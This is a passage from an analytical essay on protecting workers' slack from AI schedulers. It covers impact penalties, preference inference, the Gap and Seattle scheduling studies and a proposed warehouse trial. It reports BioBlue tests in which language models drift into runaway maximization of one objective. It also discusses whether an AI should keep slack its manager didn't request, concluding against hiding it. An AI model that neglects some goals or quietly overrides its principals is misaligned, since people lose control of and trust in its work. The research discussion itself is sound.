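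Suppose the scheduler for the shift has two auxiliary goals, each worth 100 if it leaves the current 96 minutes of slack alone, and R is the share of the shift gained for work. Cutting slack to 5 minutes gains 91 minutes, so R is 0.19. The scheduler can restore the old roster tomorrow with a single command, so the cut changes the value of each auxiliary goal by only 1, and the ratio in the formula is 2/200. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is less than 0.01. The gain is larger than the penalty, so the scheduler makes the cut.

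Now suppose the scheduler could gain the same 0.19 by dismissing the spare operators, who would be hard to replace. If this lowered one auxiliary goal by 60, the penalty would be 0.20, so the scheduler would keep them. The method can therefore protect a buffer that takes months to rebuild, but it does almost nothing to protect a daily break. It measures what the agent can still do, which a missed break barely changes, even though workers can't get that rest back.

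A designer could use auxiliary goals that describe what workers are able to do with their day, so that cutting slack from 96 minutes to 5 would count as a large change. But the designer would have to think of including workers' free time, and the method is appealing partly because designers can't list every constraint that matters.

Two other features make the penalty less suited to protecting slack. First, it applies to gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent might otherwise increase its abilities by avoiding shutdown, but it would also penalize a scheduler for giving rest back to workers who have too little. Second, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If it removes one minute of slack a day, it receives a small penalty each time, and each new cut is compared with the already shortened break rather than the original 96 minutes.

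Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise λ after each bad outcome and lower it after good ones, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

### Existing practice as evidence

A system could also learn what people value from how they have left things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that Alice sends across a room with a vase in the way. Alice forgets to mention the vase, but it is still intact after she has been walking around the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

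Their algorithm calculates, for many possible sets of preferences, how likely someone with those preferences, acting sensibly but imperfectly, would have been to leave the room in its present state. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to that state, then selects the preferences that make the state most likely. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and its stated task.

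The same reasoning works for a fruit break. Suppose managers review the break every year, with a 30 percent chance of abolishing it if nobody values it and a 2 percent chance if people do. A break that nobody values has a 3 percent chance of surviving ten reviews, and one that people value has an 82 percent chance. Surviving ten reviews therefore multiplies the odds that people value the break by about 29. A scheduler that used this calculation could protect the break even if no one had told it to.

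An AI office assistant could learn which hours to leave free from the gaps in past calendars. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can take either a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, so the robot should too. Similarly, if nobody had scheduled a meeting between noon and one for two years, that would be evidence that people want to keep lunch free.

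This inference depends on people having been able to act otherwise. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about it and the robot broke it. Much of the slack that AI now threatens has also survived without anyone having a real chance to remove it. Short pauses in office work, for example, lasted because nobody had a good way to fill them, so their survival is weak evidence that people value them. This method therefore offers the least protection where new technology makes slack removable for the first time.

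It can also preserve bad habits. The algorithm assumes that people have already arranged the world as they want it, so the preferences it infers tend to favor leaving everything as it is. In a warehouse where workers get 5 minutes of slack, it could infer that people want 5 minutes. But Shah and colleagues model one person, whereas a roster reflects bargaining between managers and workers. Long breaks may also be left over from a machine that the company has since replaced. Asking people about the inferred preference would help separate these cases, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask when the inference conflicts with its instructions.

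The original experiments used tiny simulated worlds and gave the algorithm their complete rules. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots and reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it. Applying the idea to a workplace is harder because the workplace's present state depends on many people and on events that left no trace.

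### Reserved times and places

A designer can also put certain hours or places outside the optimizer's control, whereas the methods so far leave it in charge of the whole shift. The Jewish sabbath is an old example. From Friday evening until Saturday night, it forbids whole categories of work, however useful a particular task might be, except to save a life. A scheduler with a similar rule would have no authority to assign tasks during the reserved hours or to collect data about those hours.

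Closing the hour from noon to one in the 480-minute shift gives a V of 7.06, the same as a floor of 60 minutes. But V leaves out two advantages of the closed hour. Everyone is free at once, which was necessary for banana time, and nobody falls behind by stopping when everyone else does. The second advantage matters most where people fill their own pauses with work, like the employees who sent prompts to an AI over lunch. An AI tool could support the closed hour by holding its results until one o'clock.

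Reserved time is more disruptive where customers can't wait. The pharmacist who is busy 80 percent of the time receives almost ten customers an hour and could serve about two and a half more. If she closes for an hour, she needs about four hours to clear the line that builds up. A workshop that can make pieces ahead of time avoids this backlog. The pharmacy could stay open by staggering lunch breaks, but then the staff would no longer eat together.

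An optimizer can also push the work lost during a reserved hour into the hours around it, as it does with a floor, so the limit on pace is still necessary. A breakroom without cameras or scanners offers little protection if the system records when workers leave and return to their stations, because it can still penalize long breaks.

### Overrides

A right to override lets people deal with cases the designer didn't foresee, but only when they have a chance to use it. A tool that makes a new recommendation every three minutes, like Amazon's, produces 160 in an eight-hour shift. If a manager has time to consider 20 of them, the other 140 take effect by default. Requiring approval for each change would prevent this, but a busy manager may approve everything.

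Overrides can also remove slack, since a manager under pressure may cancel a break that the system had planned. A designer who wants to protect slack should therefore make it easier to add than to remove. For example, workers could pause an assignment without giving a reason, while a manager who shortened a break would have to record why and return the time later. If the company counts overrides as failures, as Amazon planned to, people will use them less even when overriding is the right choice.

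### States that arise only as by-products

Some of what people value in slack may be impossible to produce by design. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that certain mental and social states come about only as by-products of actions people take for other reasons, because trying to produce them prevents them. Elster (1983), in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, gives spontaneity as an example. People commit what he calls the moral fallacy when they try to bring about such a state because it would be desirable, and the intellectual fallacy when they see that it exists and assume somebody deliberately produced it. In an earlier article with the same title, Elster called attempts to produce these states an "excess of will" and considered them a form of hubris.

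Banana time seems to fit. If a roster told Ike to take Sammy's banana at a set time, Ike would still take it and Sammy would still protest, but the joke depended on nobody having ordered it. A company would commit both fallacies if it credited its own policies for how well the operators got along and then introduced a daily fruit ritual in every department.

The method of Shah and colleagues risks something similar, because it treats the present state as the result of what people were trying to achieve. This does no harm when a robot only avoids breaking a vase. But in another of their tests, the robot saw apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted them there, and picked more. A scheduler that inferred that people like banter and began arranging it would probably spoil it.

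Elster's argument is weaker against floors and reserved hours, which provide time and company and leave the rest to the people concerned. His core case is a person trying to produce a state in himself, and it is often easier to create the conditions for that state in someone else, as a good host does. A worker can't become spontaneous by deciding to, but her employer can give her an hour in which she might. Indirect methods may also work on oneself, and the chapter of *Sour Grapes* that contains the argument has a section on "technologies for self-management".

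The difficulty returns when the system measures what people do with the time. Suppose a company finds that teams that chat during breaks keep their members longer, and it adds minutes of conversation to the scheduler's objective. The scheduler might seat talkative people together, prompt quiet ones to join in, and shorten breaks in which nobody speaks. The breaks would no longer be slack, because they would serve a measured purpose. Workers who knew about the measure would also have a reason to chat for show.

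Designers can therefore probably specify slack as an amount of time, with conditions on notice, overlap and freedom to leave, but not as the good things that people do with it. Specifying the time also needs some care, since students enjoyed a break less when they had fixed its exact time in advance. A rule could, for example, guarantee 20 shared minutes between ten and eleven and let the group choose when to start. The scheduler would record only that the group had taken its 20 minutes, not whether they had joked, argued or sat in silence. A manager who wanted to know whether the break was worthwhile would have to ask them.

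## How to test whether protected slack is real and worth its cost

Workers can say whether they enjoyed a break, but not how the year would have gone without it. Researchers can estimate that by randomly assigning some workplaces more slack than others. An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap came fairly close to this design.

### Stable schedules at Gap

Gap's software wrote each store's schedule from a sales forecast and a labor budget. If a manager went over budget, headquarters sent the whole district an email with the store's name in red. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe what happened when some managers tried to make the schedules steadier, which often meant overriding the software. The trial covered 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Managers in the treatment group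 agreed to five practices:

- Workers could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.
- Shifts started and ended at standard times.
- Each worker kept roughly the same days and hours from week to week.
- A core group of part-timers got a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
- Stores that seemed short of staff at certain times got extra hours, which headquarters paid for.

The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random. The other three had helped to develop the practices and stayed in the treatment group, so there were 19 treated stores and nine controls. Shortly before the trial, Gap began requiring two weeks' notice of schedules in all its American stores and banned on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours beforehand. The control stores had these two improvements too, so the trial measured only what the five practices added.

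Managers complied well with the notice rule. Excluding three stores that kept losing their managers, about 90 percent of schedules were published two weeks ahead. The five practices had less effect. In the best quarter, 66 percent of a typical worker's scheduled shifts fell at a consistent time of day in treated stores, compared with 62 percent in control stores. In weeks when the practices were in force, 41 percent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule, compared with 46 percent in other weeks. Only 77 people got the soft guarantee. Part-timers got no extra hours on average, although about half of them wanted more.

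The change was modest partly because store managers controlled only part of the problem. Changes in customer traffic explained just 30 percent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed shipments and promotions at the last minute and sent executives on visits. One manager used 70 hours of labor to prepare for a visit that never happened.

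Even so, Williams and colleagues estimated that the practices raised median sales by 7 percent and sales per hour of labor by 5 percent. Saravanan Kesavan, a member of the team who also ran the override experiment at the car parts retailer, published a fuller analysis with colleagues in 2022. *Doing Well by Doing Good* compares stores by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how well they complied. Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?* (2026), a review by a scheduling-software vendor, reports that the analysis found a 3.3 percent rise in sales, a 1.8 percent fall in hours of labor, and a 5.1 percent rise in productivity. The sales gain is less than half the earlier estimate but still large for a shop that did nothing to attract more customers.

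Experience may explain part of the gain. Overall turnover didn't change, but long-serving staff in the treated stores became less likely to leave, and they presumably sell more than newer staff. Managers also said that people with regular shifts knew where the stock was and arrived on time because they caught the same bus every day.

The effects on workers were weaker. *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) analyzed surveys from 697 workers, 48 percent of those eligible. Self-rated sleep quality rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, or 6 to 8 percent. Most of the other six outcomes, including work-family conflict and severe food insecurity, showed no clear change. Financial difficulties fell, but only in models that adjusted for income and other circumstances.

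The sleep result is encouraging but may not hold up. By chance alone, a single comparison would produce a result this strong about 1.6 percent of the time. With seven independent outcomes, at least one would look this strong about 11 percent of the time. The statistical model accounted for lasting differences between stores, but not for unusually good or bad years at a store that affected everyone who worked there. With only 28 stores, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published margin of error.

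### How much of the Gap trial was about slack

Of the five practices, only the extra staffing added spare capacity. The app gave workers some freedom to rearrange their hours, which is another kind of slack. The other three mostly made schedules more predictable.

The extra staffing was also very small. Thirteen stores received it, at a total cost of about $31,200, or $2,400 each, which buys 200 hours at $12 an hour. The published sales figures imply that an average store used roughly 500 hours of labor a week, so the extra staffing added about 1 percent over the 35-week pilot. Total labor in the treated stores still fell. The trial is therefore good evidence that steadier schedules can pay for themselves, but weak evidence that idle capacity can.

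Comparing the 13 stores with the six that got no extra staff can't separate the effects of extra staffing and steadier schedules either. The researchers chose the 13 because their data suggested that more staff would raise sales there, so those stores would probably have responded differently anyway. Separating the effects would take a trial that assigned the two changes independently, with some stores getting one, some the other, some both and some neither.

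Higher sales per hour are also weak evidence about slack, because they rise both when a store keeps its best people and when everybody has less time to stand still. One manager said customers were happier once there was "someone on the floor and someone able to ring", which suggests less strain in at least one store. A trial of slack would have to measure workers' pauses directly.

### A scheduling law in Seattle

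In July 2017, Seattle began requiring large retail and food-service employers to give two weeks' notice of schedules, among other protections. Because a city can't randomly assign a law to half its workers, *Evaluating the Impacts of the Seattle Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (Schneider, Harknett and Irwin, 2021) compared Seattle with other cities. It used surveys of 755 Seattle workers before the law and 624 shortly after it, along with 5,402 and 7,328 workers in the comparison cities.

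The method subtracts the change in the other cities from the change in Seattle. Suppose the share of workers who sleep well rises from 40 to 48 percent in Seattle and from 40 to 43 percent in the other cities. The estimated effect of the law is then 5 percentage points. This removes lasting differences between the cities and any trend they share, but it counts the effects of anything else that happened only in Seattle as effects of the law. For example, the city was also raising its minimum wage in stages, which could have improved workers' finances. *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021), a report on the law's second year, therefore also gives results for alternative comparison groups.

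Surveying thousands of people in other cities adds limited precision when the Seattle samples are smaller. For an outcome that about half of workers report, samples the size of those in the early evaluation give a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, even before allowing for survey weights. About 90 percent of the variance behind that margin comes from the two smaller samples in Seattle.

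Harknett, Schneider and Irwin's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* found that Seattle's scheduling law made schedules more predictable and improved happiness, sleep quality and economic security, but had no effect on psychological distress. CLEAR, in a US Labor Department review of the paper, notes that the design was nonexperimental and relied on workers' own reports. Still, sleep also improved in the Gap trial, which has different weaknesses, so the two studies together make that finding more credible than either would alone.

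Under the law, workers learned earlier which hours they would have free, but like most of the Gap practices, it gave them no additional free time. A test of protected slack should therefore give workers at every workplace the same notice of their schedules. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the benefits of knowing one's schedule to slack.

### The four-day week

A shorter work week gives workers more free time. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues), the largest study of shorter work weeks in 2025, followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries. The trials lasted six months, and pay stayed the same. Before each trial, the organization reorganized its work to become more efficient.

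Most people in the four-day week trials didn't gain a full day off. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* reports that average weekly hours fell 13 percent, from 39.2 to 34.0, by the companies' count, and that only 82 percent of the companies offered a standard four-day week. Hours at the comparison companies hardly changed. At the trial companies, burnout fell by 0.44 points, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved. Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being* reports that the 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern.

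The comparison group had only twelve companies, and the study did not randomly assign companies to a shorter week. According to HealthDay (2025), the researchers acknowledged that the companies that took part were already interested and may have cared more about their staff to begin with. Employees also had a reason to describe the change favorably, because they knew a good result might make it permanent. The journal initially rejected the paper after four reviewers had commented, then reconsidered on appeal, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* (2025).

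A company that expects the same output from a shorter week may also find the time by cutting people's pauses. Suppose an employee spends 39 hours at work, working for 34 and pausing for five. If her week shrinks to 34 hours and her tasks stay the same, she loses all her pauses. She has as much slack as before, but in one block at home instead of scattered through the week with her colleagues. If the company also cuts three hours of useless meetings, she can keep three hours of pauses and has three more hours of slack than before.

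Fan told Scientific American, in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, that she too had worried people might "work very rapidly to get the job done" and feel worse, but stress fell instead. That is reassuring about the overall result, but it doesn't show what happened to the pauses. Many people would happily give up five scattered hours for a free Friday, yet they might also miss the company, as Ike and Sammy would have. A burnout score would record only the net effect.

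### Testing language models

A company can test in simulation whether an AI system balances several needs before letting it draw up rosters. BioBlue, the benchmark on which language models drifted toward maximizing one measure, does this with very simple tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, giving each model ten trials of 100 steps per task, with written feedback and a score after every step.

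In one task, both models had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and they largely managed this. In another, they harvested food from a supply that regrew, and did moderately badly. One took too little, and the other took too much but never exhausted the supply.

The models failed worst when they had to manage two quantities. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept the first within a few units of its target but began adding to the second, increasing the amount by five units each step. By the end it was adding 325 units per step and had overshot the second target by almost 11,000. The two quantities were independent, so overshooting the second did nothing to help with the first.

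The last task resembles the 480-minute shift. At each step, the model divided ten units between two goals, each with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 until the end it gave all ten units to the first goal. A scheduler like this would start with a reasonable roster, but within two weeks it would stop giving anyone a break. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still ignored the first goal from step 6 onward.

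Pihlakas and colleagues report that such failures were frequent on the tasks with two objectives, but they publish examples rather than failure rates. In a post about the benchmark, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that models fail at different moments and in different directions, so averages can hide the problem. In their examples, the Claude trial ended with totals of 1,076 and 154 for the two objectives, and the GPT trial with 125 and 1,105. Averaged across the two trials, the totals are about 600 and 630, which look almost balanced.

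This is a good reason not to average the totals, but counting the trials in which the model failed would avoid the problem. Ten trials are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. A model that never failed in ten trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a failure.

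The cause is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that a model may increasingly copy its own recent actions, so a slight tilt toward one goal becomes a pattern. Another hypothesis is that training rewards a simple weighted sum of goals, which makes neglecting one of them look acceptable. A tester could check the first hypothesis by showing the model the current totals but hiding its past choices. If the drift stopped, a company could protect its rosters by having the system write each one without seeing the previous one.

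Both models are now old and were small even for their time, so these results are a poor guide to what current models would do. A newer benchmark, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), tested five stronger models in a long grid game with unreliable information and changing conditions. Nobody told them to be efficient or to maximize a score, yet they traded off finishing the game against using fewer steps and incurring fewer penalties. The models' rankings also changed with the conditions. A scheduling agent might likewise try to save time without being asked, perhaps only in some circumstances.

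A test for such an agent could follow BioBlue's structure. The agent would be told to leave each worker between 60 and 100 minutes of slack, and would write rosters for 100 simulated days while orders surged and people called in sick. A run would fail if slack stayed below 60 minutes for five days in a row, and the tester would need about 300 runs without a failure to be confident that failures were rare. A program that enforces a minimum would catch these failures in use, but the test would show how often it would be needed.

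### A proposed trial of protected slack

Simulations can't show whether people benefit from the slack. The proposed trial below, which uses assumed numbers, would test that in 40 warehouses with 250 workers each, all using the same scheduling software for a year.

Twenty of the 40 warehouses, chosen at random, would give workers 30 minutes of protected, paid slack in every eight-hour shift, on top of existing breaks. Workers would take 20 of those minutes together, at a time the group chose within a loose window, and the other ten whenever they liked. Time at the station would fall from 450 minutes to 420, so these sites would lower their output targets by 6.7 percent. All 40 sites would give two weeks' notice of schedules. The other 20 would get the slack a year later if the trial went well, which should make their managers more willing to take part.

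**Did slack really increase?** If managers quietly expected the old output, the protected minutes could replace pauses between items, as in the example of the floor on breaks. The researchers should add the protected minutes to the pauses, and count slack as increased only if the total rises by at least 20 minutes.

They should also measure how long workers take over each item, because people could keep their pauses by working faster. Faster work may mean that managers are pushing people, or that rested people work better. Rising errors and complaints of strain would suggest pressure from managers, while steady or falling ones would suggest that rest is helping. An outside team could take the timings from existing scan records without showing them to managers or feeding them to the software, since closer tracking might remove the pauses it was meant to count.

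**Did people benefit?** The main outcome would be exhaustion after work, which workers would rate on a four-point scale. The trial would also record sleep, quitting, errors, late packages and injuries. During the year, no site could add exhaustion, sleep or injuries to the software's objective or to managers' targets. Otherwise people would have a reason to improve the figures without helping workers, such as by discouraging tired workers from answering the survey.

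**How many sites would it take?** The Gap trial's effect on sleep, 0.2 points, is a reasonable guide to the smallest improvement worth detecting. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the usual formula gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8²/0.2² ≈ 251 workers in each group.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. But workers at one site share managers, equipment and bad weeks, so 50 answers from one warehouse carry less information than 50 from different ones. To allow for this, the researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per site and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between sites. With 50 respondents per site:

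| ρ | Respondents per group | Sites per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 374 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 866 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 1,481 | 30 |

If ρ is 0.05, the trial would need 18 sites per group, so 20 would allow for two dropping out. A pilot survey should estimate ρ first, because the number required depends heavily on it. Surveying more people at each site would reduce that number only slightly. If all 250 workers at each site received the survey and 48 percent replied, as at Gap, each site would supply about 120 answers, but the trial would still need 15 sites per group.

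Injuries are too rare to be the main outcome. Detecting a 20% drop from Amazon's 2023 injury rate would take about 5,400 worker-years in each group, even if all the sites were alike, and twenty warehouses would supply only 5,000.

At $20 an hour, the protected time costs $10 per shift in wages, or $2,300 a year for someone who works 230 shifts. Fewer resignations could recover some of this. If replacing a worker costs $5,000, the slack would have to prevent 46 resignations a year per 100 workers to pay for itself through retention alone, which seems unlikely. Faster work after a break could make up the difference. The trial would measure both resignations and work speed.

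A company could still decide that slack is worth paying for because its workers want it. To find out how much they want it, the researchers would have each treated site vote at the end of the year on whether to keep the slack or exchange it for a raise. The size of the raise would vary across sites, and the company would have to honor each vote. Each site should decide as a group, because a worker who exchanged only her own 20 shared minutes for a raise would also take that shared time away from her colleagues.

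The following results would be good evidence against protecting this much slack in warehouses like these. Suppose total slack rose by 25 minutes per shift, but exhaustion improved by only 0.03 points. With 20 sites per group, the margin of error would be about 0.13, which would rule out an improvement of 0.2. Suppose also that resignations, errors and injuries didn't noticeably change, that the slack cost the company the full $10, and that workers at most sites voted to give it up for a $6 raise. The company could then pay the $6, save $4, and leave most of its workers happier.

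If the results were just as disappointing but total slack hadn't risen, the trial would have tested a badly enforced floor instead of slack. The sites would have provided breaks on paper, but workers would have made up the lost time between them.

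## Should the system keep slack without being asked?

A company that runs a trial and holds a vote can learn how much its workers want slack. Most AI scheduling systems won't have that evidence. A clinic manager might ask an AI assistant to book as many appointments as possible, without mentioning the half hour after lunch when the eight nurses are usually free together. The assistant could fill the half hour, leave it free or ask about it.

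The argument for leaving it alone has four premises:

1. The objectives people give AI systems omit some of what people want, and slack is a likely omission.
2. Lost slack can be hard to restore.
3. People often notice what slack was worth only after they have lost it.
4. A system that is unsure what people want should prefer mistakes that people can easily correct.

If all four hold, the assistant should leave some slack even though nobody asked for it.

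### Incomplete objectives and efficiency's bad name

There is strong evidence that objectives are incomplete. Pieces per hour leaves out banana time, and a ride-hailing company's costs leave out most of what drivers lose by waiting. But the assistant can't infer from an omission whether the clinic has too little slack or too much. The 480-minute shift that began with 200 minutes of slack improved for a while as the optimizer cut that slack. The manager's request also leaves out the patients who would welcome an earlier appointment.

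If efficiency means the rate at which a process turns what people have into what they want, then slack that people value is part of what they want, and an efficient system would provide it. Some people distrust efficiency in general, which is odd on this definition. If a care home saves money by leaving its residents alone all day, its managers chose the wrong goal.

The definition is sound, but it is little help to people who can't say exactly what they want. A manager who tries to make a care home efficient will probably start with what she can count, such as filled beds and minutes per resident. Her attempt can therefore make the home worse, although efficiency as defined could not. Nobody seems to know how often this happens, and many efficiency drives, such as those that speed up blood tests, leave everyone better off.

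Defenders of inefficiency add that measures tend to pass from their designers, who know their flaws, to people who have only the numbers. They also point out that long-standing habits may contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. And they complain that supporters of a failed efficiency drive can always blame a lack of efficiency, so no failure counts against the idea. But defenders of inefficiency can likewise blame any failure on too much measurement. For example, they could say that a school with little left for teaching after paying for tests measures too much, but that school is also wasteful by any sensible definition.

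These arguments are good reasons to distrust a particular measure, but they don't show that inefficiency is good in itself. A clinic where nobody remembers to order bandages is inefficient, and that inefficiency doesn't give the nurses any rest.

### How hard slack is to restore

The assistant can restore the nurses' half hour with one change to the calendar. The nurses can't get back the rest they missed, but a week of missed breaks is usually a small loss. Restoring the half hour becomes harder once other people's plans depend on it. After a month, patients have appointments in those slots. The eight daily half hours also add up to 20 hours a week, so when a nurse resigns, the manager may replace her with someone part-time and would then have to recruit again to restore the breaks.

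Shared habits may be even harder to rebuild. Ike and Sammy's ritual depended on a history of jokes, and a new group in the same room might never develop one. The premise therefore holds for some slack but not for a good deal of it. The assistant can often tell whether it holds by checking if anyone has committed the time to something else yet.

### Hindsight

At the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, some employees realized only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. This supports the third premise, though the evidence comes from interviews at one firm. Gosline, a researcher quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, reports that people are poor judges of how much they gain from AI and often don't recognize when friction has improved their performance. If the same is true of slack, some people won't notice its value even after losing it.

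People can also overstate how much slack was worth once they have lost it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some people a mug and found that they wanted about twice as much to sell it as others would pay to buy one. Nurses who miss their half hour may be reacting partly to the loss itself.

The premise also poses a problem for the argument itself. If people discover the value of slack only by losing it, a system that always keeps slack prevents them from discovering it. They would learn more if the system made a short, reversible cut and then asked them about it.

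### What uncertainty recommends

Suppose the half hour costs the clinic $10 per nurse per shift. The assistant estimates a 30 percent chance that the nurses value it at $25 each and a 70 percent chance that they value it at $2. Its expected value is $8.90, so an assistant that had to decide permanently would fill it. But the assistant can spend 20 shifts finding out how much the nurses value the half hour. The table compares four policies over a year of 230 shifts, assuming that the nurses answer accurately.

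| Policy | Expected net gain per nurse |
|---|---|
| Keep the half hour and never ask | $0 |
| Fill it and never ask | $253 |
| Keep it for 20 shifts, ask, then follow the answer | $1,176 |
| Fill it for 20 shifts, ask, then follow the answer | $1,198, minus 30% of the cost of restoring it |

Asking the nurses is worth far more than either fixed policy. The system does better to keep the half hour while asking if restoring it would cost more than about $73 per nurse, and to fill it before asking if restoring it would cost less. If the nurses can't judge the half hour until they have lost it, only filling it first will produce a useful answer.

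The four premises therefore justify leaving slack in place, where restoring it would be expensive, until somebody has asked about it. They don't justify keeping it indefinitely without telling anyone, which is the worst policy in the table. If the chance that the nurses value the half hour highly were above 35 percent, keeping it would be better than filling it, but asking would still be better than either.

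### Asking, or leaving it to law and bargaining

Asking has its own problems. A nurse whose manager reads the answers may say she is happy to give up the time even if she isn't. An assistant that asked about every gap in the calendar would also use up much of the slack it was asking about. It would do better to ask the whole group once, anonymously, and apply the answer to similar cases.

The assistant could instead do exactly what the manager asked and leave slack to employment law and bargaining. The best reason is legitimacy. Voters can remove a legislator and workers can replace a union official, but neither can remove the developer of an AI model. If one model writes rosters for thousands of employers and keeps slack without being asked, its developer's opinion about breaks becomes labor policy for all of them.

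But laws tend to come late and protect only a minimum. Only four EU countries met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, and the American quota laws protect bathroom breaks but not time to joke. Bargaining works only when workers know what they could lose and have some power to refuse. No union negotiated over the three-minute pauses in office work, because until recently nobody could put them to use.

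An assistant can help without taking over the decision. It could fill the half hours as instructed and note on the roster that the plan removes 30 minutes of shared free time per nurse per shift. The manager would then know what she was choosing, and if the nurses saw the roster too, they would have something specific to bargain over.

### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows some unrequested slack. Under the spec, a model should interpret instructions in light of the unstated goals and preferences of everyone involved, including third parties such as the nurses. When instructions are ambiguous, it should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want. It should favor actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption for the user and others. A model that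 follows these rules could well leave lunch free if the manager asked only for a sensible roster.

But OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue goals that their instructions neither state nor logically require. They must stay within the agreed scope of a task, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If the manager explicitly told the assistant to book every half hour, it could object politely but should then respect her decision. OpenAI wants the scope to specify which side effects are acceptable, such as money or time spent, and a manager could include lost breaks among them.

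*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI doesn't want its models to autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity. If the models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is the argument from legitimacy applied to all values, including slack.

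OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes mainly about teenagers and false premises, and mention no changes to the rules on scope or side effects. Models also sometimes break the rules. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages cover all kinds of behavior, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat a free half hour.

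Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives slack somewhat more support. Anthropic wants Claude to look beyond the literal request to the person's deeper aims and unstated standards, and to care about users' long-term well-being. It also wants Claude to respect existing institutions and forms of life, and to take care not to casually remake what it has inherited. A fruit break would seem to qualify as a very small institution. But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and people's right to decide matters within their own lives.

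Under either company's rules, an assistant could probably leave lunch free by default and tell the manager. Neither company would want it to hide the free time from her.

### Who pays for slack

Giving workers slack may make patients and customers wait longer. The pharmacist who is busy 80 percent of the time keeps each customer waiting 20 minutes on average. If she also takes ten minutes off every hour, however long the line is, she has 50 minutes for work that takes 48, and the average wait rises to more than two hours. If she rests only when nobody is waiting, she has 12 free minutes an hour without making anyone wait longer, but she can't rely on getting them at any particular time.

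The objection is therefore strong against breaks at fixed times in a busy service with no spare staff. But it fails against buffers that exist to shorten waits, like the operating room at St. John's. In the clinic, the assistant should count patients among the people affected, so it can't decide from the nurses' answer alone. Keeping the half hour might be right if the next free appointment is tomorrow, but wrong if it is six weeks away.

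Protecting slack could also favor people who already have plenty. Suppose the clinic's doctors have 120 minutes of slack a day and its receptionist has five. An assistant that never cuts anyone's slack by more than a tenth would leave the doctors at least 108 minutes and the receptionist at least four and a half. A system that uses existing calendars to infer what people want would have the same bias, since senior staff have more power to keep theirs clear.

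This is a good objection to preserving existing slack, but not to guaranteeing everyone the same minimum. A thirty-minute minimum would take nothing from the doctors and give the receptionist six times as much slack as she had before. If slack has the diminishing returns assumed for the 480-minute shift, an extra minute is worth 24 times as much to her as to a doctor.

### Paternalism and hidden choices

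If the assistant left the half hour empty without telling the manager, it would cost the clinic $18,400 a year. Once she found out, she would have reason to doubt everything else the assistant had told her about capacity. The Amazon managers who hid workers' hours also made their company's records unreliable.

Disclosure removes the concealment, but the assistant may still be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. If a man asks an assistant to fill his calendar and it leaves gaps because he looks tired, it is being paternalistic. He may know he is tired and want to finish his work before a holiday. In the clinic, the manager gives the instruction but the nurses lose the time, so an assistant that protects the half hour sides with the nurses in a disagreement with their employer. That may be justified, but it would have to be for reasons of fairness or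 the nurses' rights, not the manager's own good.

Busy people tend to accept whatever the software proposes, so defaults matter even when the assistant discloses them. But a roster with no slack is also a default. Somebody has to choose a starting point, and a visible half hour that the manager can fill with one click restricts her very little.

### Effort and slack

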